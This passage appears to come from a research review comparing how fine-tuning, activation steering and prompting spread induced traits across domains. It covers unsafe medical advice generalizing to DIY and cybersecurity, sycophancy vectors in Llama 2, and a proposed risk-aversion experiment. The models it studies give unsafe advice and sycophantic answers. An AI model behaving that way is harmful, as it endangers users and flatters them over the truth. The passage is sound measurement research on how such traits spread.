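The slope β measures how much the trait spreads as it grows stronger in the training domain. Models on the same vertical line of the graph give unsafe medical advice at the same rate, so they can be compared at matched strength. Suppose two training methods have slopes of 0.63 and 0.37, and both give 16% unsafe DIY advice when medical advice is 50% unsafe. When medical advice reaches 84% unsafe, DIY advice will be 36% unsafe with the first method and 26% with the second. The intercept α also matters, because a steeper line can still be lower over part of the range.

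Learning rate, weight decay and length of training mostly moved models along the same line. These settings changed how strong the trait was, but not how far it spread at a given strength. Training only three consecutive layers could change the line itself, as these slopes show:

| Training domain → new domain | First three layers | All layers | Last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: medicine → DIY, models pooled | 0.63–0.79 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.37–0.55 |
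| Unsafe: medicine → extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Unsafe: medicine → cybersecurity, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Sycophantic: law → other subjects, models pooled | about 1 | – | about 1 |

The ranges in the first row come from three judging methods. One method classified 25.4% of the answers as unsafe and another classified 4.3% of the same answers as unsafe, so the slopes varied much less between methods than the rates did. This gives comparing slopes an advantage over matching at a single score, which depends heavily on the judge.

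Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of training runs whose unsafe rates in the training domain differed by at most two points. Training the last three layers instead of the first three lowered the unsafe rate in new domains by a median of only 2 points. Among pairs in which both runs had a rate of at least 50% in the training domain, the median reduction was 28 points. A researcher who limited the comparison to weakly trained models would have missed most of this difference.

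The evidence on steering is much thinner. Mukherjee and colleagues steered one model, Qwen2.5-14B, towards unsafe advice, testing seven strengths at each layer. They show the steering slopes only in a graph and describe them as noisy, especially at layers where steering produced few unsafe answers at any strength. Unlike the fine-tuning slopes, the steering slopes had no consistent trend from early to late layers. This suggests the choice of layer affects steering and fine-tuning differently, but it doesn't show which one spreads unsafe advice further at equal strength. The steered model also generated text with more randomness than the fine-tuned ones, and the study included no prompted models. The study measured written advice, so its slopes may not apply to choices between gambles or investments.

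### The early comparison on sycophancy

One of the first comparisons of fine-tuning and contrastive steering had a similar design, with only one or two strengths per method. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues used the same two-option questions to build a sycophancy vector and to fine-tune a Llama 2 chat model. They then asked open-ended questions, and Claude 2 judged whether the answers were sycophantic.

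| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Adding the vector raised sycophancy from 8% to 22%, while fine-tuning raised it only to 12.5%. The researchers didn't first match the two methods on the two-option questions, but the fine-tuned models gave the trained answer on more than 95% of new questions of that kind, so steering could not have scored much higher on them. Steering therefore probably carried over better to written answers in this case, though fine-tuning on written answers might have closed the gap.

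For reducing sycophancy, the two methods' results were 1% and 2%, too close to zero to rank them. When the methods were combined, their effects were only roughly additive in log-odds. Fine-tuning towards sycophancy added 0.50 and the vector added 1.18, which together predict a rate of 32%, compared with the observed 32.5%. The same calculation for the model trained against sycophancy predicts 6%, but the observed rate was 10%.

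### A minimal experiment on risk aversion

None of these studies covers all three mechanisms at matched strength. Kocielnik and colleagues and *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* have no fine-tuned models, and Mukherjee and colleagues have no prompted ones. A fairly small experiment on one open-weight model could fill the gap:

1. Write six cautious prompts, from mild to strong, that don't mention lotteries or investments.
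2. Draw six samples of lottery questions. Use each sample to build one steering vector and to train one LoRA model, so that both mechanisms learn from the same data.
3. Measure how far each prompt lowers the log-odds of gambling on new lotteries. Tune one vector's coefficient and one LoRA model's scale to produce the same shift. This gives six matched sets, each with a prompted, a steered and a fine-tuned version.
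4. Freeze the settings and check the match on further lotteries. Give every version its own control.
5. Test all versions on 200 investment choices, 200 insurance choices and 200 choices in which one option is better whatever the attitude to risk. Present each choice in both orders.

With a range of prompt strengths as targets, the researcher can plot investment choices against lottery choices and compare slopes, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. A simple sign test needs at least six sets to give a significant result. If fine-tuning shifts investments more than steering in all six, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/64, or 0.03. With five sets, it would be 2/32, or 0.06.

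The rest of the prompt must stay the same in the lottery and investment tests. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steering towards or away from extraversion had no visible effect once the system prompt described an extraverted character. If the investment questions included an instruction to act as a bold financial adviser, a vector calibrated without that instruction might stop working, and trait strength would no longer be matched.

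Six sets would be enough to detect a large difference. If the gap between steering and fine-tuning in the log-odds of safe investments has a standard deviation of 0.2 across sets, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would be about ±0.21. If every version lowers the log-odds of gambling by about 1, the experiment could then distinguish a mechanism that carries 80% of that shift over to investments from one that carries over 50%, but it could not show that two mechanisms differ by less than 0.1.

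Choices where one option is better help interpret any gap between the models. If the prompted model makes more safe investments than the others but also rejects the more valuable of two equally risky projects, some of its safe choices probably come from following the instruction too literally. If it picks the more valuable project, the extra safe investments are better evidence that caution from a prompt generalizes more widely than caution learned from lotteries.
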